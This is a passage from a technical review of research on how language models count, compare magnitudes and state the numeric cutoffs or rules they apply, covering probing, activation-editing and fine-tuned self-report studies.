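A limit of four is far below these capacities, but capacity depends heavily on what the model counts. The table shows the same models' capacities when Dai and Fan changed the item or the separator.

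| Model | "a", commas | "aa", commas | "a", spaces | "a", section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 428 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 67 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 5 | 50 | 18 |

Most figures come from a single run, and repeated runs can differ by 20–30%, so only large gaps, such as Llama 4 Maverick's drop from 55 to 5, are informative. If Maverick counted a feature of ordinary text as badly as it counted "aa", it could not count far enough to apply even a limit of six.

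Vowels also come mixed with other letters, which makes counting them even harder. Dai and Fan tested six open models that had to answer immediately, and hid the target items among distractors. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts well within the range that the same models handled when all the items were identical. These models may have had to separate the number of targets from the length of the text, two quantities that an attention average mixes together.

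Dai and Fan also found signs of a running total. They copied the activations for the last eight to twelve items of one sequence into another sequence and had the model continue with new items. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the final answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases. Two other models did this in 9 of 20 cases and 7 of 18 cases. When a sequence has more items than a model can count correctly, a rough count can often still be read from the model's early layers even though its answer is wrong.

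Small models can lose track much sooner. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B read roughly 4,000 simulated sessions with a login system that locks the account after three failed attempts. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so only counting could reveal the lock. A probe on the model's activations identified the state of the session 88.6% of the time overall. But it was right only 50.8% of the time, about chance, when it had to distinguish two failures from a locked account in cases where a tally of events doesn't determine the answer. Stating the rule at the start of a second set of sessions raised this only to 56%.

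The probe correctly identified two failures 82% of the time right after the second one, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful steps, when it mostly indicated a locked account. It may have been detecting the time since the last failure. Two new probes, each trained on half the data, agreed on only 34% of the cases the original had got wrong, which suggests that the activations held no definite wrong count either. However, the model only read the sessions without having to act on them, so a count was of little use. The result might differ if the model had to decide whether another login attempt was allowed.

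### Counting in writing

A model can also count by writing numbers down as it goes. Hou and colleagues tested how often models do this without being told to. Five models counted repeated letters or words, or wrote a letter or word a given number of times, with targets from 10 to 100. They were told to count with visible markers, given no instruction about counting, allowed to count only "in your mind", or forbidden to count. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target.

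| Model | Told to count | No instruction | Only mentally | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 69% | 103% | 132% |
| QwQ-32B | 138% | 171% | 90% | 79% |

When told to count while writing out a list, all five models did so in every valid trial, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes. Without the instruction, only Gemini counted systematically, and in only one trial. The researchers conclude that none of the models counts spontaneously.

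For GPT-5 this conclusion looks too strong. Its average error barely changed with the instructions, and in a further test with random letters or words instead of a single repeated item, it answered perfectly without being told to count. Hou and colleagues looked for counting in the text of the answers, but GPT-5 may have counted in the reasoning it does before answering. They also excluded the task of counting a given string from this analysis, although it is the task closest to a numeric rule.

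Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer case, since its average error more than tripled without the instruction. When it counted list items without writing numbers, its activations changed steadily from item to item, as a running total would. When it wrote numbers, this steady change mostly disappeared and the largest shifts came at multiples of ten. Hou and colleagues suggest that when the model writes numbers, it needs only the last one to produce the next.

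Writing doesn't remove every error, because a model usually copies a given string before counting it and can make mistakes in the copy. In one printed example, GPT-4.1 copied a row of the letter u incorrectly and then counted its copy correctly. Dai and Fan found that two models could copy a string of identical items exactly only up to a few hundred items.

They also ran 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. They attribute this to the lack of landmarks. Writing "37 so far" doesn't help a model that can't tell which of 200 identical items was the 37th. On tasks where the model can write down a running value and find its place again, the three models they tested handled loads up to several times their counting capacity.

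Counting vowels in ordinary words is one of those easier tasks. A model can spell out "b-a-n-a-n-a b-r-e-a-d", which usually gives each letter its own token, and number the vowels as it goes. It then doesn't need to know in advance how many vowels each token contains, and it has a written "5" to compare with the limit. But it can still write "5 vowels, so Yes" under every text without ever stating that the limit is four.

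Written counting can therefore change the response curve. A model that answers immediately might miss a vowel and switch to Yes at six vowels, but switch at five when it spells the words out. If a researcher measures the curve from immediate answers but lets the model reason before stating its rule, the model might state "more than four vowels". That rule could accurately describe how the model sorts when it counts in writing but be wrong about the immediate answers on the curve.

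## From an internal quantity to a stated number

A model needs only one comparison to answer Yes or No, such as whether 2q − 9 is above zero for a vowel count of q. To write a number, the model has to pick one token out of many, so every candidate number k needs its own score. One set of scores that works is

score(k) = 2kq − k²

Suppose a model holds a count q internally and gives each number k it could state a score of 2kq − k². This equals q² − (q − k)², so the k closest to q scores highest. With five vowels, 5 scores 25, while 4 and 6 each score 24. Each score needs its own weight on q and its own constant, and a small error in either can give a neighbouring number the highest score. A model could therefore sort well by a count without being able to state it.

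Stating a cutoff is even harder, because the cutoff may not be a count of anything in the text the model is reading. Nearly all the experiments below asked models to count something or to pick the larger of two numbers, so they are only indirect evidence about stated cutoffs. They suggest several explanations for a wrong number, each of which predicts a different pattern of errors.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

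In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each contained. On lists of common words, the models were right 30–89% of the time. When a model was wrong, a linear probe on its activations at the point of answering still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases. Always guessing the most common true count would have been right in only 11–26% of those cases.

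*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies counting letters within words, has the closest result to a vowel rule. It reports that the correct count was readable from earlier layers even when the model gave the wrong number, but was sometimes lost before the position where the model answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that probes in the middle and later layers were more accurate for lists of one repeated token, which some models miscounted, than for lists of different tokens, which they counted correctly. The wrong answer became dominant 85–93% of the way through the network.

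Garcia (2026) proposes a geometric reason in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. Garcia found that as the count rises, activations change in a direction nearly perpendicular to the weights the model uses to score each digit (cosine at most 0.032). A higher count then hardly changes any digit's score, as if the weight on q in the formula above were close to zero for every k.

The repairs suggest that this is only part of the problem. Garcia retrained only the weights for nine digits in Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy at counting animals in a passage then rose from 13.7% (guessing would give about 11%) to 60.7% when it could choose only among those digits, but it scored 0% when it could write freely. Retraining part of the attention mechanism instead gave 83.1% in free writing. Garcia's main probes read the count where the passage mentions the animals, but the model answers from the last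 token of the prompt, so getting the count to that token seems to matter as well as reading it there.

Even if each digit's weights are nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents the count, together they could pick up more of the count than any one digit's weights do. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests the answer tokens' weights jointly.

If models misstate cutoffs because of a faulty readout, the limits they state should contain the same errors as their counts. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, and its wrong answers were often nearby even numbers. If this model learned the rule "at least 11 items", it might state "at least 12", but it should rarely misstate a limit of 10. Training it to count lists correctly should then also improve the cutoffs it states, even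 if it never practices describing rules.

### What training the probe adds

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) presents evidence for a readout problem. The researchers asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The open models compared two numbers in the same notation perfectly, but most did little better than chance when the notations differed. A linear probe on their activations picked the larger number far more reliably.

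| Model | Spoken answer, one example | Spoken answer, after fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

Comparing the first and last columns is unfair to the models, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model saw one example. After fine-tuning on the same training set, the average spoken accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, which cut the gap to the probes from 39 percentage points to 5. Most of the original gap therefore came from the models' lack of practice at the task. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had two of the lowest scores because they almost always chose the second number, as in the one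 example they had seen. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first.

*RepProbe* (2026) addresses a different objection, that a probe may do a calculation the model's own output step can't. It tested video models on counting repeated actions, using a probe trained on the same final activations from which the model produces its answer. The probe and the output step are both linear, so neither can do a more complex calculation than the other. The probe was still far more accurate than the models, whose answers clustered on a few numbers, but it had the advantage of 1,000 labelled clips.

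Fine-tuning a model to sort texts creates a similar imbalance. The model gets hundreds of examples of answering Yes or No based on a quantity, but perhaps none of stating the limit it applies as a number. Practice at stating the limits of other counting rules should therefore help, and should help more than practice at describing rules without numbers.

### Larger numbers are harder to tell apart

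Weber's law describes how people perceive magnitudes such as weight or brightness. The smallest difference a person can detect, ΔS, is a constant fraction of the magnitude S:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If it is 0.2, a person who can just tell 5 from 6 can also just tell 50 from 60. People also take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together, a related finding called the distance effect. Both effects follow if the mind places numbers on a logarithmic scale with some noise, because 5 and 6 are then as far apart as 50 and 60.

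Imprecise estimates of magnitude impair a model's sorting much less than its ability to state the limit it applies. Suppose a rule has a limit of 50 words, and the model's estimates of text length have a standard deviation of 20% around the true value. If the texts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 words, the model still sorts about 91% of them correctly, because most are far from the limit. But if it states the limit with the same 20% spread, its number will be between 49 and 51 only about 12% of the time.

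Cacioli found a logarithmic arrangement in the activations for written numbers from 1 to 1,000. In both main models, it fitted the distances between numbers better than a linear arrangement at all 16 later layers examined. The models' behaviour was less consistent. Llama-3-8B picked the larger of two quantities 75% of the time when they differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other, as Weber's law would suggest. But its estimated Weber fraction of 0.20 has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36, and Mistral-7B's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

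*Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, provides the best evidence on counts rather than written numbers. In the two models they studied, which had about 30 billion parameters, neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together in the activations than neighbouring low counts. Closer spacing makes counts easier to confuse. For example, if neighbouring low counts were four standard deviations of noise apart, choosing the nearest count would give the wrong number about 5% of the time. If high counts were four times closer together and the noise were the same, the error rate would be about 62%.

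Still, a linear probe could recover the count even when the models answered wrongly, so the crowding didn't erase it. Suppressing some late parts of the network improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low counts, so those parts seem to add errors of their own.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, report a distance effect in a model trained only on artificial sequences, with no human text. They put up to 8,192 examples of comparisons between three-digit numbers in its prompt. The model picked the larger number 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when the ratio was 14 to 15.

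The model could produce these results without a graded sense of magnitude, by comparing only the first digits and guessing when they match. Two three-digit numbers with a ratio of 1 to 2 always have different first digits, so this method would get all of those pairs right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, it would get about 68% right, if the larger number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The model's scores are almost exactly the same.

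Some researchers think that models store numbers digit by digit. Cacioli summarises work by Levy and Geva, who found a separate circular code for each decimal digit, and by Kadlčík and colleagues, who found wave-like codes across several model families. In Cacioli's own data, the number of digits explained 8–15% of the variation in distances between numbers and logarithmic size explained 55–63%, so both kinds of code may be present. They would lead to different mistakes. A logarithmic code makes 47 easy to confuse with 45 or 50, while an error in the tens digit of a digit code gives 37 or 57.

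Some counts in Dai and Fan's tests are off by exactly 100, which looks like an error in one digit. To check whether Gemini 3.7 Flash loses the hundred while writing its answer, Dai and Fan had it answer in words and with spaces between the digits. The count was exactly 100 short in 31 of 62 errors with words and in 42 of 58 with spaced digits, so the format of the answer isn't the cause. The model could still make the mistake in the reasoning it writes before answering.

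If Weber's law governs stated cutoffs, their errors should grow in proportion to the limit. A model that is typically off by one at a limit of 5 should be off by about ten at a limit of 50. Rounding to the nearest ten would produce an error of at most five. Nobody seems to have tested whether errors grow in proportion to the limit.

The counting results give some reason to doubt that models rely only on a blurred magnitude. With a 20% spread, a model would count ten items exactly only about 20% of the time, yet the median model in Dai and Fan's tests reliably counted up to 50 identical items before its accuracy collapsed. Such a model must have something more precise, at least for simple lists.

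Uncertainty could also push stated numbers downward. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that larger ones are rarer. On the fitted curve, a number twice as large appears about 59% as often. A model uncertain whether its limit is 40 or 80 might therefore state 40, the more common number.

### A scale that runs low

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to count 25 apples in a photograph by placing a numbered tag on each. It missed one apple, placed 24 tags and answered 24, which matched its own tally but not the number of apples.

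A stated cutoff could be wrong in the same way, as in the earlier example of a model that always misses one vowel. The error could also grow with the count. If a model registers ten words as eight and twenty as sixteen, it can apply the rule "more than ten words" perfectly but state it as "more than eight words".

Models tend to miscount in a consistent direction, but that direction differs between models. The table shows their answers for Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of common words.

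| Model | Correct | Wrong answers that were too low | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |

If this explanation is right, the cutoff a model states should match its own count of texts near the cutoff it applies. With true limits of 5, 10 and 20, the model in the example should state 4, 8 and 16. When writing, it should make the opposite error and produce too many words. If it stops once its internal count reaches eight, it should write ten words when asked for a list of eight.

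A probe trained on the true counts can't detect that a model's internal scale runs low. If the model represents ten items as eight, the probe learns to map that to ten and looks perfectly accurate. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the number the model gave. On the lists that models got wrong, this probe was right 40–76% of the time, compared with 85–96% for the probe trained on true counts. If the wrong answers were the true counts on a shrunken scale, both probes should have been about equally accurate. This is evidence against a uniform scale error in most of these models, but the comparison is less clear for Llama and OLMo, whose wrong answers concentrate on a few numbers.

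The model may also state its limit in the wrong unit. If ordinary text averages 1.3 tokens per word, a limit of 13 tokens works out to ten words, but a model that sorts by tokens might describe its rule as "more than 13 words". When the text uses rarer words, which usually take more tokens, the model should switch to Yes at fewer words but still state a limit of 13.

Ait Hou and colleagues found little sign of this confusion when they asked models directly for a count. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. For lists with an even number of items, some containing several words, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items in 65–78% of cases and the number of words in at most 12.5%. However, the question told the models what to count. A model that learns a limit from Yes and No labels has to choose the unit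 itself, and the model in the line-break study based its estimate of the character count on the number of tokens.

### An explanation from another route

A model can also produce an explanation by a process that has little to do with how it got the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is how people usually explain addition in the texts a model learns from.

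The same could happen with a counting rule if one path turns 2q − 9 into Yes or No, while a question about the rule activates another path that rereads the examples or produces a familiar phrase. The "throw" sentence from fine-tuned GPT-3, which resembles a description from its training, would fit this account. Some correct statements would fit it too. If the examples in the prompt rule out every rule except "more than four vowels", the second path can infer that rule even when the model's answers don't change until six vowels.

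A researcher could test this by moving the cutoff the model uses and leaving unchanged everything the second path might draw on. For example, they could lower the score for Yes by a fixed amount on every text, so that the cutoff moves from 4.5 to 5.5. If the model has a separate path for explanations, its stated rule will still be "more than four". But this edit acts on the last step of answering, so an unchanged statement would be weak evidence of a separate path. Changing the cutoff earlier in the network would be a better test, if the model represents it there.

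Dai and Fan found that number answers leave the network through a common set of directions in the late layers. These directions become active at nearly the same depth whether the model is counting, copying a number from the prompt or retrieving one. To state its limit, a model presumably has to pass the limit through these directions. When the limit is only the ratio of two weights, as in 2q − 9, there is no separate quantity to pass, so the model may not be able to state it.

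### Showing that a model uses a count

Reading a count from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes. Dai and Fan tested this in six open models. A probe could read the count at the last token of the prompt at every depth they tested. Yet when they changed the activations along the probe's direction so that the probe read a different number, the models' answers stayed the same at essentially every point.

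Copying all of the final layer's activations at that token from another prompt did change the answer to match the other prompt's, even when the researchers restored the original value of the count read by the probe. So those activations held the answer, but not in the direction the probe had found.

Edits at the counted items worked better. Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item position, starting from the middle layers. Three models' answers moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added or subtracted, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. The other three models didn't respond. Cacioli also found that the location of the edit matters. In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, shifting a number's size changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as a random shift did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

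When an edit has no effect, the model may still use the quantity in another layer, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. An edit that does have an effect is more informative, provided random edits don't have the same effect.

For the vowel rule, a researcher could take texts with four vowels and raise the model's internal count by one while it labels them. In the earlier example, the model answered Yes to 27% of texts with four vowels and 73% of texts with five. If it labels texts by the edited count, the share of Yes answers should rise from 27% to about 73%. The researcher can then repeat the edit and ask the model how many vowels each text has. If the edit changes the labels but not the stated count, the model uses the internal count to choose between Yes and No but not to choose a number word, as a faulty readout predicts.

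To test whether a stated cutoff comes from the limit the model applies, a researcher could edit that limit. The researcher could compare activations from prompts whose examples set different limits, find what changes with the limit, and use that difference to raise it from four to six. If the same internal limit produces both the labels and the statement, the response curve should move up by two and the model should state "more than six". If only the curve moves, the statement comes from somewhere else. If only the statement changes, the edit has changed something the model uses to describe rules but not to apply them.

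Researchers also need to check whether such edits spoil correct answers. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late part of Qwen2.5-32B, which corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right. They also tried this kind of edit on Gemma-2-27B, which also tended to answer odd lengths with even numbers. It fixed only 5.5% of Gemma's errors on odd lengths, compared with 20–25% in two Qwen models, so the same error can have different causes in different models.

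When a model counts in writing, a researcher can edit the tally without touching the activations. Jia and colleagues did this with images, secretly adding or removing one tag after the model placed its first set. The models that could point precisely changed their answers to match the edited tags. With the vowel rule, a researcher could change a written "4 vowels" to "5 vowels" and let the model continue. A switch from No to Yes would show that the answer depends on the written number.

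## What fine-tuned models report about quantities they have learned

If a model has learned a rule through fine-tuning and the prompt contains no labelled examples, any correct number it reports must come from its weights or be a guess. Fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to describe counting rules, but its prompts still contained 32 examples, so that result doesn't cover this case.

### Reporting hidden weights

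Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character chose between two items of one kind (Macbeth between condos, Thor between refrigerators), and five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, described each item. The researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, and the character always preferred the item with the higher score:

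score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here wᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and aᵢ is the item's value on that attribute, rescaled so that all attributes have the same range. The training data included 50 choices per character but no weights. The weights could not be guessed from common sense, because a character was as likely to want a small condo as a large one.

Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated the weights it was using from those choices. They also asked it in ten separate prompts how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, and averaged its answers. The table shows the correlations between the estimated and reported weights.

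| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Used, and reported by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Used and reported, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Used and reported, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers further trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. The training also improved the models' reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. For these new characters, the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest such correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

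Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find their weights through introspection. Training the models on choices might also have taught them to state matching weights.

The reports counted as correct were the target weights rather than the weights the model used, so that the model couldn't improve just by learning to report its leftover common-sense preferences. With a cutoff, this method could teach a model to state the intended cutoff even if it applies a different one.

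### A good correlation with the wrong numbers

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Plunkett and colleagues also standardised both sets of weights to the same mean and spread before comparing them. If a model overstated every weight by 20 points, or doubled every weight, the correlation would be the same.

Doubling every weight doesn't change which of two items a model chooses. Suppose a model uses weights of 30 for natural light and 40 for quiet, and condo A is ahead by 0.5 on light while condo B is ahead by 0.4 on quiet. B wins by 16 to 15, and with doubled weights it still wins, by 32 to 30. But if 20 is added to both weights, A wins by 25 to 24. A report that overstated every weight by 20 would therefore predict the wrong choice, but wouldn't lower the correlation between reported and actual weights.

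Reported cutoffs can be off by a constant amount or by a constant factor, and both errors matter, but correlation detects neither. Suppose three models answer Yes above 4, 8 and 12 vowels. If they report cutoffs of 6, 10 and 14, or of 8, 16 and 24, the correlation between reported and actual cutoffs is 1, even though every report is wrong.

A model could also produce correlations like those in the table by getting only the direction of each weight right. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, and a model reports 50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one, the correlation is 0.87. If it gets the direction right 81% of the time, whatever the size of the weight, the correlation is 0.54. At 93%, it is 0.75. GPT-4o's reports may well reflect more than the directions, but the correlation doesn't establish that. A report that gives only the direction, such as "Macbeth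 likes quiet", is equivalent to a qualitative paraphrase such as "texts with a lot of vowels".

Even if the reports do contain information about size, a correlation of 0.75 is too weak to determine a cutoff. With cutoffs spread evenly from 1 to 20, the typical error is about four counts, even after the best possible rescaling. Reducing that error to half a count would require a correlation of about 0.996.

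The task also lacks the constant term that a cutoff needs. In the earlier example, the model scored Yes by Δ = 2q − 9, so its cutoff was 9 divided by 2. The weights in Plunkett's task correspond to the 2, but nothing corresponds to the 9, because a constant added to both items' scores cancels out. The models therefore never had to learn or report a cutoff.

### Coins that all seem to be 0.8

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found a case in which models' answers contained information about a number they had learned, even though their preferred answer was always the same. They fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4 on single flips of four imaginary coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half the copies and 80% for the other half.

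When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the copies trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of the preference which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 copies and all 8 GPT-4 copies had been trained on. A model that always states its limit as "more than five" might likewise give that answer a higher probability when the limit really is five. A researcher who records only the most likely answer would miss this difference.

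The models also exaggerated the biases when they predicted flips. They gave a probability of about 0.82 to a side that came up 70% of the time, and 0.97 to one that came up 80% of the time. The answer "0.8" for the 70% coin is therefore close to the probability the model used in its predictions, though it overstates the coin's actual bias.

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models were reporting each coin's true bias or the bias they had learned. They had the models write a short program for each coin that included its probability of heads, then scored this number against each bias. Scoring against the learned bias instead of the true one raised GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-3.5's, so the researchers call the result inconclusive.

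### A function with a cutoff

*Connecting the Dots* also seems to contain the only published case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on a numeric cutoff and then asked the model to state it. They trained GPT-3.5 on 19 functions at once, each with a random six-letter name. Each training example gave one function's output for a whole number from −99 to 98. One of the functions returned True for inputs of 3 or more and False otherwise. This rule is numeric but involves no counting, since the input is already a number.

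The model saw each input about 13 times for each function, so it almost certainly saw 2 labelled False and 3 labelled True. Only one whole-number cutoff fits those labels. Gaps in the examples therefore couldn't explain a wrong answer, though they often can with a short prompt.

The researchers then asked the model to write code for the function and ran the code on a range of inputs. This test treats "at least 3" and "more than 2" as equally correct and, if the range includes 2 and 3, catches errors at the boundary. But the researchers only plot this function's score alongside the others. They don't report which cutoffs the model gave when it was wrong, or show where its own answers switched from False to True. About 53 of the 1,000 prompts that tested the model's outputs concerned this function, so most likely none of them used the input 3, and a model that switched at 4 could have got them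 all right.

A multiple-choice version of the question reveals even less about the number. The wrong options came from the other 18 functions, and only one of those, a test for even numbers, also returns True or False. So in about three-quarters of the questions, the correct option must have been the only one describing a function that returns True or False.

GPT-3.5 showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, another function in the set, and often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Yet it defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, and in a separate run with larger constants it did well even on functions such as x + 883. The errors therefore don't seem to grow with the size of the constant, although Weber's law would predict that they do. Treutlein and colleagues can't explain the difference and warn that results for single functions are noisy.

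A cutoff is probably harder for a model to state than a constant that a function adds. One example, such as an input of 19 and an output of 24, is enough to show that a function adds 5. When the outputs are only True or False, the model has to combine what it learned from inputs on both sides of a cutoff of 3 to identify it.

Prior expectations can also override what a model has learned. In a third test, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. When the unnamed city was one of five world-famous cities, such as Paris or Tokyo, the model named it correctly 56% of the time. When it was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. A preference for round numbers could similarly distort the limit a model states.

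In this study, the fine-tuned models couldn't reread their examples, but they still did better than GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt. The prompted model essentially failed on the coins and the cities. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had thousands of examples and the researchers didn't let the prompted model write out any reasoning.

The names may also have helped. When Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of two functions without naming either, the models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly but identified the functions poorly, though better than a baseline. A model trained to sort texts usually learns an unnamed rule too, so a researcher can't ask about the rule by name.

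### When reports catch up with choices

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the test of hidden weights on Qwen3 models, whose internals can be inspected. They trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Their decision score is the correlation between the target weights and the weights a model used, and their faithfulness score is the correlation between the weights it used and the weights it reported.

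| Saved copy of Qwen3-32B | Decision score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose long before it could report how it was choosing, and its reports later improved without any training on reporting. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't report its preferences.

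This pattern isn't typical of all models. Atkinson and colleagues picked the settings for this run from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings gave good faithfulness. In Google's Gemma-4 models, faithfulness either rose with the decision score or stayed low. When Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout, without the early collapse. The early copy may have been able to work out its preferences by imagining a few choices, although that would be inference from its own behaviour, not direct access to the weights.

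To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, and checked how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. The faithful copy responded to the removals 5 or 6 layers earlier than the unfaithful one, which suggests it stored the preferences nearer the start of the network. The researchers think this may matter because the layers that turn information into words can use only information from earlier layers. A preference stored after those layers could still affect a choice between A and B, but not a report.

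An experiment with Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, supports this explanation. The model's reports were poor when its adapter covered every layer. They were much more faithful with an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and the model still chose well. Adapters limited to later layers gave faithfulness scores around or below zero, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer trainable weights.

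The researchers also estimated which parts of the adapter mattered for each task in 32 faithful and 32 unfaithful models. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in faithful models (average similarity 0.34) than in unfaithful ones (0.08). In faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In unfaithful models, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation in Claude, which explains addition by a different route from the one it uses to add. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score can't show that a particular model is unfaithful.

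The same reasoning would explain why a model might be unable to state a cutoff. If fine-tuning builds the 9 in 2q − 9 into the last few layers, it comes too late for the model to put into words. A researcher could try to prevent this by training only the early layers on a vowel rule and checking whether the model states the limit more accurately. This may not work as well as it does for preferences, because the model can attach a preference for quiet to Macbeth's name as soon as it reads the name, but it can't compare a vowel count with a limit until it has counted the vowels.

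### Rules that models follow but can't state

The forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve four tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them about the rules. In one task, the prompt contained two tables, one giving a number for each Greek letter and the other a colour for each number. Given a pair of letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and answer with the colour for the difference. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, the answer was the colour for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so memorising them did not help.

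The researchers also trained a version in which the model had to add the two numbers. It often stated this rule correctly, but it had guessed addition at a similar rate before training. They suspect that models also guessed the rule in a task where they sorted numbers in increasing order, because that is the obvious way to sort them. Even there, the models sometimes claimed to sort by the length of the written number and then alphabetically.

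On chess puzzles and an invented board game, the models got better at choosing moves but not at explaining them. Llama made up rules for the invented game. Gpt-oss-20b kept responding that it didn't know the rules, even after a separate round of training in which it could reason before each move. That response doesn't provide the rules, but it doesn't mislead the way made-up rules do.

Training can even make a model's reports worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One method trained it on recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, and another rewarded it for leaving them out.

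| | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which the model said a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The untrained model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 was a guess, and the fall to 0.16 and 0.07 in the trained models matters less than it seems. The more important result is that the trained models followed the ban about nine times out of ten but could name little of it.

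The last row suggests why, since the models stopped mentioning the ingredients even when asked what a chef would use. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress certain words, and a model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble saying that it avoids garlic. This explanation wouldn't apply directly to a vowel rule, since training a model to answer Yes or No doesn't teach it to avoid the word "four".

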